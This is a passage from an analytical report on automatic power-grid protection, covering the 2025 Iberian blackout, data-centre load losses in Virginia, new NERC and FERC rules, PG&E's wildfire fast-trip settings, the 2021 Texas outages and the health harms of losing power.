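
Load-shedding relays respond to falling frequency. Frequency fell only late in the 90 seconds, after so many plants had disconnected that generation no longer met demand. When the relays began to operate at about 12:33:19, the grid was already losing synchronism and high voltage was still causing plants to disconnect.

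Cutting off customers was the right response to the shortage of power, but it made the voltage problem worse. The customers' motors and other equipment no longer absorbed reactive power, and the lines that had supplied them absorbed less because they carried less power. In the slides *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (June 2026) describes a loop in which load shedding raised the voltage, more generators tripped, and frequency fell further.

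EPRI more cautiously says that load shedding "may have exacerbated" the high voltage. The panel's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by customers and generators during the final collapse. The direction of the effect is therefore well established, but its size is not. Plants were already tripping within a second of one another, so the grid might well have collapsed even if the relays had not operated.

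Two other factors made the grid harder to save. During the earlier swings, operators had set the direct-current link to France to carry a constant amount of power. This was a sensible way to damp the swings, but it meant that Spain kept exporting electricity while its own supply was failing. Load shedding can also cut off local solar generation along with demand, as in the Vermont example.

A defence plan for high voltage would need different measurements and actions. It could connect reactors and stop tap changers from pushing more voltage back onto the main grid. The design is harder when frequency is too low and voltage too high at the same time, as in the last ten seconds in Spain. The low-frequency rule would then disconnect customers whom the high-voltage rule would keep connected, so designers need to decide beforehand which rule takes priority in which areas.

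### The argument over blame

The Spanish government gave its account in June 2025. According to pv magazine, the minister responsible, Sara Aagesen, blamed the system operator for poor planning and generators for absorbing less reactive power than expected.

Red Eléctrica has disputed its share of the blame. In its own report, Red Eléctrica (2025) concluded that some plants had disconnected incorrectly and that others had broken the rules on voltage control. It said it had calculated how many plants it needed in its usual way, which assumes that every plant will meet its obligations. When the panel's final report came out, Red Eléctrica (2026) issued a statement headed "Red Eléctrica no falló" ("Red Eléctrica did not fail"). The statement lists the root causes as two oscillations, incorrect disconnections, and generators' failure to control voltage as the rules required.

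That list leaves out several items in the panel's own diagram, including the reactors that Red Eléctrica's staff switched by hand and the small margin between permitted voltages and those that trigger disconnection. The company also says the report shows no breach or conduct by it that could have caused the blackout. But the panel states that it did not intend to assign liability, so the absence of such a finding doesn't clear the operator or the generators.

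Much of the dispute is about whether it was reasonable to plan on every generator supplying its required reactive power. The panel found that several large conventional generators had done so less than 75 per cent of the time, and Red Eléctrica can fairly complain about that. EPRI replies that the required values may not have allowed for the technical limits of particular plants, especially nuclear ones.

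The rule was also a poor basis for planning. Compliance was based on one reading every five minutes, and 75 per cent of the readings in each hour, or nine out of twelve, had to be adequate. A plant could miss its target for a quarter of an hour and still pass, while the collapse took about a minute and a half. A generator could have complied fully with the rule and given no help when the voltage rose. Generators that failed the test faced no financial penalty.

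The generators and the operator are both right about each other to a fair extent. The generators delivered less than the operator had counted on, and the operator had relied on unusually few of them. In April 2026, CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones. CNMC is not a wholly detached judge, since it had confirmed that Spain's 400 kV grid could at times reach 435 kV.

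### What the panel recommended, and what has changed

The panel based its recommendations closely on the weaknesses it found. Almost all the recommendations would replace a manual step or a badly chosen setting with a better fixed rule.

| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Operators switched shunt reactors by hand | Control them automatically |
| Renewable plants absorbed a fixed fraction of their output | Have plants respond to voltage wherever possible |
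| Spain allowed voltages close to the point of disconnection | Apply the European range of 380 to 420 kV strictly |
| Plants disconnected too early | Verify protection settings, and investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation |
| Small solar systems disconnected on high voltage | Require them to ride through it |
| Defence plans responded mainly to frequency | Detect rapid voltage changes and act on them |
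| Load shedding could disconnect solar generation | Block it on circuits that are sending power to the grid |

The advice to investigate every unexpected trip may prove the most valuable, and it needs no new equipment. If a plant's overvoltage protection is set too low and disconnects the plant under ordinary conditions, the trip does little harm and reveals the wrong setting. Spain had many disconnections triggered by high voltage in the years before the blackout, and EPRI found little published about their causes.

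The panel's recommendations are all voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Bialek reports that by June 2026 Red Eléctrica had begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, and that Spain had adopted further rules to strengthen voltage control. These measures address what the panel considered the central problem. In his summary of the response, Bialek does not mention automatic reactors, corrected protection settings or a new defence plan.

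Rooftop systems will probably take longest. Each has its own inverter, with settings that the grid operator usually can't read remotely. After rapid disconnections of solar panels blacked out Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner sent people door to door to collect the records of thousands of inverters.

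## Whether many sound local decisions make a safe system

In Spain, some of the plants that disconnected were protecting themselves from a real overvoltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further for the others. Data centres in the United States have created a similar problem from the customers' side of the grid. When voltage dips, a data centre can switch to its own batteries and generators within milliseconds to keep its computers running. If dozens switch together, the grid loses thousands of megawatts of demand without warning. Many of these data centres run AI systems, but ordinary voltage-sensing equipment makes the switch, following fixed rules.

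A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. Planners have long prepared for losing large power stations, but not for losing this much demand at once.

Suppose an area has 100 data centres of 30 MW each, and each disconnects from the grid in 2 per cent of voltage dips. If they disconnect independently, an average dip removes two of them, or 60 MW, and the chance of losing more than ten in the same dip is less than one in 100,000. If all 100 have the same settings and measure the same dip, they disconnect together, so 2 per cent of dips remove all 3,000 MW and the rest remove nothing. The average loss is still 60 MW, and an owner could not tell the two cases apart from one site's records.

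### How a data centre leaves the grid

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can take over from the grid almost instantly. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes central units of 2 to 5 MW and units of 3 to 4 kW in individual computer racks. When the incoming voltage drops too low, both kinds power the computers from batteries. They switch back when the voltage returns to normal, which usually takes a fraction of a second. The batteries last long enough to cover a short disturbance or the time a backup generator needs to start.

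A diesel rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. Staff usually have to reconnect the UPS to the grid by hand, so a voltage dip lasting a twentieth of a second can take the site off the grid for much longer.

Some sites also count disturbances. Typically, after three within one minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. The rule makes sense for one building, since repeated dips suggest that something is still wrong and each one uses some of the battery. But the count can reach three either because the grid is failing or because relays are repeatedly attempting to restore a single broken line.

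### July 2024: six dips from one broken part

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. The fault was permanent, so each automatic attempt to reclose the line caused another short circuit. Relays cleared all six short circuits correctly, but the voltage nearby fell to 25–40 per cent of normal during each one.

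| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | Both ends of the line reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | One end recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | The other end recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | The first end tries again |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | The other end tries again |

A counter set to three dips in a minute reaches its limit at 15.9 seconds. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres, and NERC found that the customers' own equipment had disconnected all of it. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, so operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it.

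The reclosing relays and the counters both worked as their owners had set them. If the line had reclosed only once, as PJM's 500 kV lines do, there would have been two dips, and counters set to three would not have operated. Extra reclosing attempts can restore a line to service when a fault takes longer to clear, but nobody can weigh that benefit against the risk of triggering the counters without knowing how the counters are set.

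### July 2026: about 3,800 MW

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area on 17 February 2025. The loss on 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and the local electricity company, Dominion. According to these findings, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its fitting, which had apparently overheated because its bolts were badly tightened. Relays cleared the resulting short circuit in two or three cycles, and no breaker stuck.

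| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 a.m. | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end recloses and trips again |
| 7:56:33 | Dominion records a loss of 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end recloses for the last time and locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Dominion records a second loss, of 1,099 MW. A capacitor bank disconnects |
| 7:57:54 and 7:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
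| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two reactors connect to lower the voltage |
| About 8:06 | PJM's supply and demand are back within the permitted balance |

PJM attributes the second loss to high voltage caused by the first. That would make it a small cascade, in which one group of data centres disconnected to protect itself and so caused another to disconnect. However, the line reclosed twice more in the 15 seconds before the second loss, so further voltage dips may have contributed. The first loss came just after the third and fourth dips. That timing would fit counters like those that operated in 2024, but the preliminary findings do not identify counters as the cause.

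The figure of about 3,800 MW is the net fall in demand. PJM's total dropped by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 MW in its own area. The two recorded losses add up to more, 4,069 MW, perhaps because some sites had returned before others left. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 3,000 MW, and POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) repeats a Reuters report of more than 3,000 MW. These lower figures most likely cover only the first loss.

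Machines made every decision in the first minute and a half. Relays opened the line, the data centres' controls switched them to backup power, and nearby generators automatically absorbed reactive power to hold the voltage down. PJM's operators then ordered power stations to reduce their output. The area control error, which measures the imbalance between supply and demand, had reached 3,928 MW, and the operators brought it back within its limit in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. Automatic equipment and operators corrected the voltage. The data centres kept running on backup power and returned to the grid within half an hour, and neither PJM nor Dominion reported that any other customer lost supply.

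The eastern grid is so large that frequency peaked at only 60.092 Hz. If the rise grew in proportion to the loss of demand, a loss of about 20,000 MW would raise frequency by half a hertz. Voltage is the more immediate danger because it depends on local equipment. Dominion's two main clusters of data centres can draw up to 4,248 and 2,186 MW, though not necessarily at the same time, so a larger loss than the one in July is possible.

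### Why owners choose sensitive settings

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained that data centres are "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like" and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, disagrees about the 2024 event. In a POWER Magazine commentary written in a personal capacity, Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong and blames a failure to coordinate two protection schemes.

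For one owner, the choice is easy. If p is the chance that a dip will crash the computers, D the cost of a crash and c the cost of switching to the battery, then switching is worthwhile when:

p × D > c

If a crash costs a data centre's owner $1 million and switching to batteries costs $10 in wear, the owner should switch even when the chance of a crash is just over one in 100,000. These figures are invented, but real ones would probably lead to the same decision. The calculation leaves out the harm to the grid, which was negligible when data centres were few and small. As the industry grew, companies copied designs from campus to campus, so similar sites now respond to a voltage dip in the same way.

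The owners also argue that servers cannot get through a deep voltage dip on grid power alone. A server's power supply typically stores enough energy for about 20 milliseconds, but the dips in 2024 lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and removed most of the voltage, so the battery had to take over. For dips that deep, "ride-through" can only mean returning to the grid promptly once the voltage recovers, and most of the trouble in 2024 came from sites that did not return.

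### What NERC has required so far

Data centres have not had to follow NERC's standards, so NERC started with the grid companies, which do. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious of its three kinds. Such an alert needs the approval of NERC's board, and its recipients have to reply, in this case by 3 August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out seven actions for grid companies:

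- list the settings and other data they need to model computing sites
- study at least once a year how close areas with such sites are to instability
- decide which changes at a site call for new studies, including studies of protection
- test sites through a set process before they enter service
- take measures on the grid so that normally cleared faults do not cause a loss of load
- install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances
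- improve communication with the sites

Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, sums up the fifth action as no decrease in load after a typical fault. It is the hardest action because a grid company cannot reset a UPS in a customer's building, though it can change its reclosing sequence or add equipment that controls voltage.

On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year, making a voluntary timetable mandatory (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC aimed to have its board adopt them in December (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). The proposed standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*,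 2026). NERC had submitted a proposal to FERC by the end of November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

This first set of standards covers the conditions for connecting a site and the data that planners need for their models. It will not require any data centre to ride through a dip, but Wharton expects a standard in 2027 to set minimum ride-through requirements.

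Regional rules are ahead of national ones. Texas has had ride-through requirements for large computing sites since 1 August 2026, and a draft paper from a NERC working group recommends them as the starting point for the continent. *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that PJM cited the July event when it asked FERC in November to approve requirements of its own.

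### Who would pay for the changes

Ride-through is easier to design into a new site than to add to an existing one. Savalia says some sites need only new settings, others need changes to software that suppliers never meant customers to adjust, and others need a redesign that takes years. Some equipment cannot support ride-through at all. Owners would also have to install recorders, hand over their settings, and run tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are working.

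Under the draft rules in PJM (2026), an owner who expanded an existing site to 50 MW or more after 1 November 2026 would have to make it comply as part of that work, at the owner's expense. The draft has a separate category for sites whose owners had begun a connection study or signed an agreement by that date.

If the grid company adds reactors or other equipment instead, its customers, including households, normally pay for it. FERC has asked six grid operators for rules that keep other customers from having to pay for upgrades a large user needs. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the operators' proposals, which concern the network and do not settle who pays to alter a UPS.

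There is a good case for charging the owners, because they benefit from sensitive settings while everyone else bears the risk. Owners of older sites can fairly reply that they followed the rules in force when they built them. Savalia suggests an incentive for owners, since a company that wants to be paid for reducing its demand on request will find few buyers if its sites also disconnect without being asked.

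### A simulation with more AI on the grid

The data-centre events show what happens when many devices share a rule. Learned controllers and AI agents could have the same problem if many companies bought them from one supplier, but no grid yet has enough of them to test this. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) looked at a different danger in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a non-peer-reviewed working paper for the US research organisation RAND.

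They adapted a game in which some operators choose how much power to generate and others how much to consume. In simplified form, each operator's score is:

score = own benefit or cost − λ × |generation − demand|

The second term penalises every operator when supply and demand do not match, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step the program picks one operator at random to change its choice, unless a communication failure has cut that operator off. Operators usually choose the action with the best score but sometimes choose a poor one.

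"AI-enabled" operators in the game could consider every possible action, while the rest could consider only small changes to what they were already doing. The researchers gave this ability to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type, or to six operators of only one type. They ran each arrangement 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

With three AI-enabled operators of each type, the grid's total score improved quickly and stayed fairly stable. With six or more, a growing number of runs fell into a much worse state and did not recover. The score in that state was about 300 times as far below zero as the average final score with one or three operators of each type. An operator with a full range of actions could occasionally make a large mistake that operators limited to small changes could not make up for.

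The researchers also tested AI that decided faster, lost contact less often or picked the best action more reliably. None of these improvements caused the same slide. When they gave the AI-enabled operators the other advantages but limited them to small changes, the slide disappeared. This is modest support for an action envelope that limits the size of each step, although the limit also kept the final score well below the best runs.

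The simulation contains no AI system, only a setting that widens an operator's choices. It does not model overloaded power lines or cascading failures. The researchers could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and their version sometimes fell into the bad state even before they divided the operators into two groups. RAND's article for general readers overstates the work when it describes "thousands of simulations of a working power grid", because the researchers ran a game about 1,400 times across the four kinds of AI. The paper gives a reason to test AI controllers together before many companies adopt them, but no estimate of how many would be too many.

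### Making local decisions fit together

Staggering the sites' settings would stop them all from leaving the grid at once. In July 2024, a counter set to four dips in a minute would have operated only five seconds later than one set to three, but a counter set to five would not have operated at all. Sites with higher limits would use more of their batteries, so someone would have to decide which owners accept that. Staggering cannot help in the first few milliseconds of a deep dip, when every site needs its battery. Savalia would abolish counters that keep a site off the grid for hours, and wants grid companies to publish their reclosing sequences so that owners can design around them.

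PJM (2026) proposes ride-through limits for both voltage and frequency, and requirements for how a site's demand recovers after a fault. The recovery requirements matter more for deep voltage dips. As with Spain's power plants, the limits have to cover high voltage as well as low, or one group of sites disconnecting could still cause a second group to disconnect. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected them during minor disturbances, and it adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

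Planners cannot check any of this without accurate models of the sites. Where planners in Texas doubt a site's settings, they assume that the site disconnects and stays off once voltage has been below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds. For July 2024, that assumption would have shown every affected site disconnecting at the first dip, although most of the load left at the third. A model that included only the batteries would err the other way and show the load returning after each dip. Planners also need to model the counter that keeps a site off the grid after repeated dips, and they need a recorder at the site to check whether the counter behaves as the owner says.

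Sites also need a plan for returning to the grid. A site that returns within a second corrects the imbalance it caused. After ten minutes offline, operators have turned power stations down, and 3,800 MW returning at once would leave the grid short of power. If that load returned evenly over half an hour, it would add about 127 MW a minute, which power stations can match much more easily. NERC recommends writing such rates into the agreements between grid operators and large customers. A sensible rule would let a site return automatically if the voltage recovers within a few seconds, and otherwise make it wait for the grid operator's permission, since by then a person has time to decide.

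## Whether disconnection is the safe choice

Designers usually treat "off" as the safe state because disconnected equipment can't overheat, explode or electrocute anyone. That is right for a broken power line lying on the ground. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the pumps that cool the fuel afterwards still need electricity. When the Iberian blackout shut down Spain's reactors, diesel generators had to supply their safety equipment. A data centre that leaves the grid can also run on its own batteries and generators, but most homes have neither.

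Losing power is dangerous for someone at home who relies on an oxygen concentrator, which extracts oxygen from room air. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, report that home concentrators typically have no battery and that portable ones run for two to eight hours. Patients usually also have a spare oxygen cylinder, but its size varies. An automatic disconnection can therefore protect the equipment and the people near it while endangering someone several miles away.

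### California's fast-trip settings

California's electricity companies have set their relays to disconnect lines faster in areas prone to wildfire. PG&E, the company involved at San Bruno, calls its version Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (EPSS). PG&E began in 2021 with a pilot on 11,500 miles of local lines, according to *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, a page from the state regulator, CPUC. The settings now cover 46,000 miles and about 2 million customers, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). Filsinger monitors PG&E's safety work under an arrangement the regulator approved.

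A local line usually has several protective devices between the substation and the customers. Engineers normally set the devices nearer the substation to wait, so that a fuse close to the fault can melt first and cut off only a few homes. During that wait, the fault current keeps flowing and can ignite dry grass. EPSS removes most of the wait. PG&E and the regulator say the power goes off within a tenth of a second, while Filsinger puts the full clearing time at nine cycles, or 0.15 seconds. The relays still trip by fixed rules, without using AI.

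The time matters because of how much heat a fault releases:

energy = current² × resistance × time

In 2026 PG&E is testing a "zero-delay" version on ten circuits, for use only in the more extreme fire weather. It shortens the clearing time from nine cycles to four. If the current stays the same, this reduces the energy by about 55 per cent, which matches the largest reduction PG&E claims.

The same speed causes unnecessary outages. A bird, or a branch that brushes a line and falls clear, can produce the same brief surge of current as a branch that is about to burn. With ordinary settings, the line might stay in service or a fuse might cut off only one street, but with EPSS a device further upstream may open first and cut off many more people.

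PG&E normally sends staff to inspect the line before restoring power. The inspection is slow but risky to skip. Filsinger reviewed PG&E's reports on 39 fires that started on the utility's equipment in 2025. Five of the fires began when PG&E re-energised a line that still had a fault from contact with vegetation.

Inspectors find no cause for about 32 per cent of EPSS outages, although PG&E suspects that many involved a branch or bird that was gone by the time they arrived. PG&E's own work triggered about another 14 per cent, sometimes without the crew realising that they had cut off more customers than planned.

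A related system, Downed Conductor Detection, gives a better idea of how many trips prevent a fire. It detects the pattern of current that arcing produces, for example when a wire has fallen on ground that conducts poorly. It caused 217 outages in 2025, and PG&E judged that 45 of them (about 21%) had probably prevented an ignition. The year before, it was 55 of 360 (about 15%).

### How many fires the settings prevent

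PG&E credits EPSS and Downed Conductor Detection with a 69 per cent reduction in ignitions. The figure covers days when the company's Fire Potential Index is at R3 or higher, on a scale that ends at R5. To allow for differences in weather between years, PG&E uses a rate:

ignition rate = ignitions that spread more than one metre / (miles of line × days in those conditions)

It then compares the rate on protected lines with the average for 2018 to 2020, before EPSS existed. Filsinger's report gives 69 per cent in one place and 65 per cent in another. The lower figure may be left over from the previous year, since PG&E's *EPSS fact sheet* (2025) gives 65 per cent for 2024. Both figures come from PG&E, and Filsinger says it did not independently confirm most of the information PG&E provided.

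Dividing by the number of dangerous days is a sensible but incomplete correction, because it treats a calm day at R3 and a windy day at R5 as the same exposure. If the years since 2021 had fewer of the worst days, the rate would have fallen even without new settings.

The uncorrected counts vary widely from year to year. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) lists 57 reportable ignitions in high-risk districts in 2025, about 58 per cent below the average for 2019 to 2021. But Filsinger's figures on fire size add up to 64 such ignitions in 2023, 95 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. EPSS was in use in all three years, so the count can change by about half even with EPSS in use throughout. The weather was also milder in 2025.

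PG&E was also clearing trees, burying lines and fitting insulated wires during this period. The weather-corrected ignition rate across its high-risk districts had been falling steadily since 2017, four years before the EPSS pilot began, so some of the 69 per cent is probably part of that earlier trend. Separating the effects requires data on individual lines. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) compares the cost, reliability and safety of PG&E's measures, using weather and vegetation records for 25,000 miles of high-risk line.

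EPSS very likely prevents a substantial number of fires, because a shorter fault releases less heat and ignitions have fallen sharply, but the exact percentage is much less certain. The evidence for even faster settings is weaker. PG&E found that ignitions in the more extreme fire weather were about 4.5 times as frequent when devices waited more than 60 milliseconds, but the comparison covers only 20 ignitions over four years, 11 of them with the longer delays.

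The reduction comes with outages that averaged 137 minutes in 2025, slightly longer than the smallest portable oxygen concentrators can run. Filsinger reports that over the past few years the average duration has fallen by 29 per cent and the number of customers affected by each outage by 15 per cent. The number of outages has stayed roughly the same. Excluding days with major events, the average customer across PG&E's territory lost power for 224 minutes in 2025, compared with 276 in 2024 and 96 in 2015. Filsinger attributes the increase since 2015 partly to EPSS and planned shutoffs, and partly to PG&E's decision to spend less on reliability and more on preventing fires.

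### Planned wind shutoffs

PG&E also turns lines off before anything has touched them, when forecasters expect dry, windy weather. People make this decision, often a day or more ahead. PG&E counts four such shutoffs in 2025. One ran from 19 to 22 June, according to its *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission*.

Advance notice gives planned shutoffs a considerable advantage over EPSS. A patient can charge a battery, order another oxygen cylinder or stay with relatives. But a planned shutoff cuts power to everyone on the chosen lines for as long as the wind lasts, even if no branch falls, whereas EPSS cuts power only after a device detects a fault.

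After a shutoff, PG&E inspects the lines before restoring power. In 31 shutoffs over seven years, it found 1,442 cases of damage or hazards that could have started a fire. This is good evidence that the weather was dangerous, though nobody knows how many of those cases would have led to a fire.

PG&E had hours to decide what to disconnect in October 2019 and still made a serious mistake. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Shutoff* (2023) recounts that the company began cutting off local customers at noon but left a nearby 230 kV transmission line in service. At 9:20 p.m., a fault on that line started the Kincade fire, California's largest wildfire of the year, so the area burned even though customers there had lost power. *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2020) infers from PG&E's statements that companies mostly considered wind speed, fire risk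 and voltage level when choosing which lines to shut off. It proposes comparing the fire risk removed by shutting off each piece of equipment with the supply lost.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) supervises planned shutoffs, which people decide on, much more closely than automatic shutoffs triggered by fast-trip settings. PG&E paid a $928,600 penalty for breaking the rules on planned shutoffs during one event in October 2023. CPUC's *SED Monthly Performance Report* for December 2025 says that formal guidance on fast-trip settings "has been limited". Companies have no general duty to report fast-trip outages separately, although PG&E does because CPUC's president required it in 2021.

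### Texas, February 2021

Disconnecting customers can also reduce the supply of electricity. In February 2021, severe cold in Texas raised heating demand and froze power stations and gas wells. The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), by NERC, its regional bodies and the federal regulator FERC.

At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, the grid operator ERCOT began ordering local companies to cut off customers. Power stations kept failing, and shortly before 2 a.m. the grid's frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, barely above the 59.3 Hz at which automatic load shedding starts in Texas. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, relays could have begun disconnecting more power stations, and the whole grid might have collapsed. Operators stopped the drop in frequency by ordering further cuts.

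This was manual load shedding, and it worked because the shortage grew over minutes rather than seconds. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for several days.

Gas wells, processing plants and the compressors that push gas through pipelines often run on electricity. Many of their owners had not registered them as critical, so local power companies did not know to spare them from the cuts. Cutting their power reduced the gas supply to power stations, which then generated less electricity, and this prolonged the shortage.

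The official figures suggest that this loop was real but not the main cause. Gas supply problems accounted for about 27 per cent of the unplanned failures and reductions at power stations. Loss of electricity accounted for roughly a fifth of the fall in gas production, about half as much as freezing did, and the investigators could not separate deliberate cuts from storm damage to power lines. Multiplying the two shares gives a crude estimate that the loop caused about 6 per cent of the power station losses. The estimate is crude because a lost gas well does not correspond neatly to a lost power station, but it does mean that most of the shortage would have occurred even if every gas facility had kept its electricity.

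Estimates of the deaths vary by a factor of more than three, mainly because they use different methods:

| Source | Deaths | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Houston Chronicle, April 2021 | 194 | Reporters combined medical examiners' records, lawsuits and news reports |
| Texas Department of State Health Services, December 2021 | 246 | Officials checked death certificates and reports linking a death to the storm |
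| BuzzFeed News, May 2021 | About 700 (426 to 978) | A statistical model compared all deaths in the worst week with the number expected |

A count of death certificates misses people whose doctors recorded a heart attack without mentioning the cold. A statistical estimate can include them, but it depends on the number of deaths expected in a normal week, which was hard to define during the pandemic. About two-thirds of the deaths in the state's count were from exposure to cold. None of the three methods separates the effect of the power cuts from that of the storm. Some people died on icy roads, and others would have been dangerously cold even with electricity.

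### Deaths and medical harm in the Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is easier to study in one respect, because it happened in mild weather. Its death toll helps show what losing power for most of a day can do, but it does not measure the effect of a single deliberate disconnection, because the blackout was an uncontrolled collapse.

In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used daily deaths in 22 regions since 2010 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. They allowed for temperature, season, public holidays and long-term trends, and left out the weeks with the most COVID-19 deaths. They then compared the prediction with the actual deaths over three periods they had chosen beforehand. Each range in brackets has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true figure under their model.

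| Period from 28 April | Spain, excess deaths | Portugal, excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The day itself | 14 (−59 to 80) | −32 (−71 to 4) |
| Three days | 167 (28 to 300) | 6 (−65 to 73) |
| Seven days | 72 (−202 to 319) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

Only the three-day figure for Spain, 167 extra deaths, is clearly above zero, and women aged 85 and over account for more than half of it. The reported increase of 2.4 per cent is hard to reconcile with Spain's own monitoring system, which expected about 3,480 deaths in those three days. An extra 167 would be an increase of nearly 5 per cent.

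The excess may have disappeared over the week because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Or four ordinary days may have added enough random variation to hide a real effect. The seven-day range is too wide to distinguish between these explanations.

García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used the monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days. The 95 per cent range was −35 to 330, so the result was not statistically significant. They also calculated the three-day excess for 162 days in the same part of six years, and the blackout's excess ranked twelfth, so excesses of that size sometimes occur without a blackout. The two studies analysed largely the same deaths, so their similar totals do not independently confirm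 each other.

Neither study had information on causes of death or on when each district got its power back. Individual cases are also uncertain. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, and four of the eight involved fires or fumes from candles, heaters or generators. Castro-Delgado and colleagues identified at least one death after a home ventilator failed. Burgos Conecta's *La Junta desvincula la muerte de una persona con respirador* (2025) reports that the regional government of Castile and León investigated the death of another patient, who used a respirator, and concluded that it was unrelated to the blackout.

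The strain on medical services is better established than the number of deaths. Castro-Delgado and colleagues reviewed news reports, official information and accounts from emergency staff, and found that no ambulance service in Spain had a plan for a blackout. Many patients with powered medical equipment went to emergency departments, and some people could not get through to the emergency number. The regional news outlet Aquí Medios de Comunicación reported that three Spanish emergency coordination centres handled 113 requests for oxygen cylinders or ventilator batteries on the day of the blackout.

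Hot weather can make an outage much more dangerous. Research cited by Konstantinoudis and Riou found that accidental deaths in New York rose by about 122 per cent during the August 2003 blackout, and other deaths by 25 per cent. California's fast-trip settings are most active in hot, dry weather, when people depend on air conditioning. The outages they cause are much shorter than New York's was, so the same percentages would not apply.

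### When tripping does less harm

The earlier rule for false alarms can be rearranged to give the probability of danger above which a machine should trip. Suppose a relay detects a contact that has a probability p of starting a fire, and that a real fault would have cut off the customers anyway. If C_spurious is the harm that a spurious trip does to customers and C_missed is the harm from a missed trip, tripping does less harm when:

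p > C_spurious / (C_spurious + C_missed)

Suppose an EPSS trip cuts off 1,000 customers for 137 minutes. Apart from that duration, the figures in this example are invented. If the company counts only the electricity it fails to sell, the cost is about $700. If each customer values an hour of supply at $10, the total is about $23,000. If one customer depends on powered medical equipment and the outage gives that person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, valuing a life at $10 million adds $10,000. An ignition might do $2 million of harm on average on a dry, windy day, and $20,000 on a damp day.

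| Harm counted for a spurious trip | Trip above this probability, dry and windy day | Trip above this probability, damp day |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, $700 | 0.03% | 3% |
| Customers' lost supply, about $23,000 | 1% | 53% |
| Lost supply and medical risk, about $33,000 | 2% | 62% |

PG&E judged that Downed Conductor Detection was right about 21 per cent of the time. On the dry day, a device with that record should trip whether the company counts only lost sales or the harm to customers. The choice of what to count matters most in ordinary weather. On the damp day, the device should trip if the company counts only lost sales, but not if it counts the harm to customers.

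This is a good reason to switch sensitive settings off when the fire risk falls. Until 2025, PG&E left about a third of its inland circuits on EPSS for the whole peak season once they had first qualified. It now matches the settings more closely to the risk, though it normally decides only once a day. In 2025 it tried a tool that lets field staff check the current weather after a trip and restore power without inspecting the line if, for example, rain has removed the danger. Staff used it in 11 outages, nine of which averaged 21 minutes, while the other two lasted less than five.

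The formula treats each trip separately, which is sometimes wrong. Medical risk rises sharply once batteries run out, so one ten-hour outage may do far more harm than five two-hour ones.

### The engineers' reply

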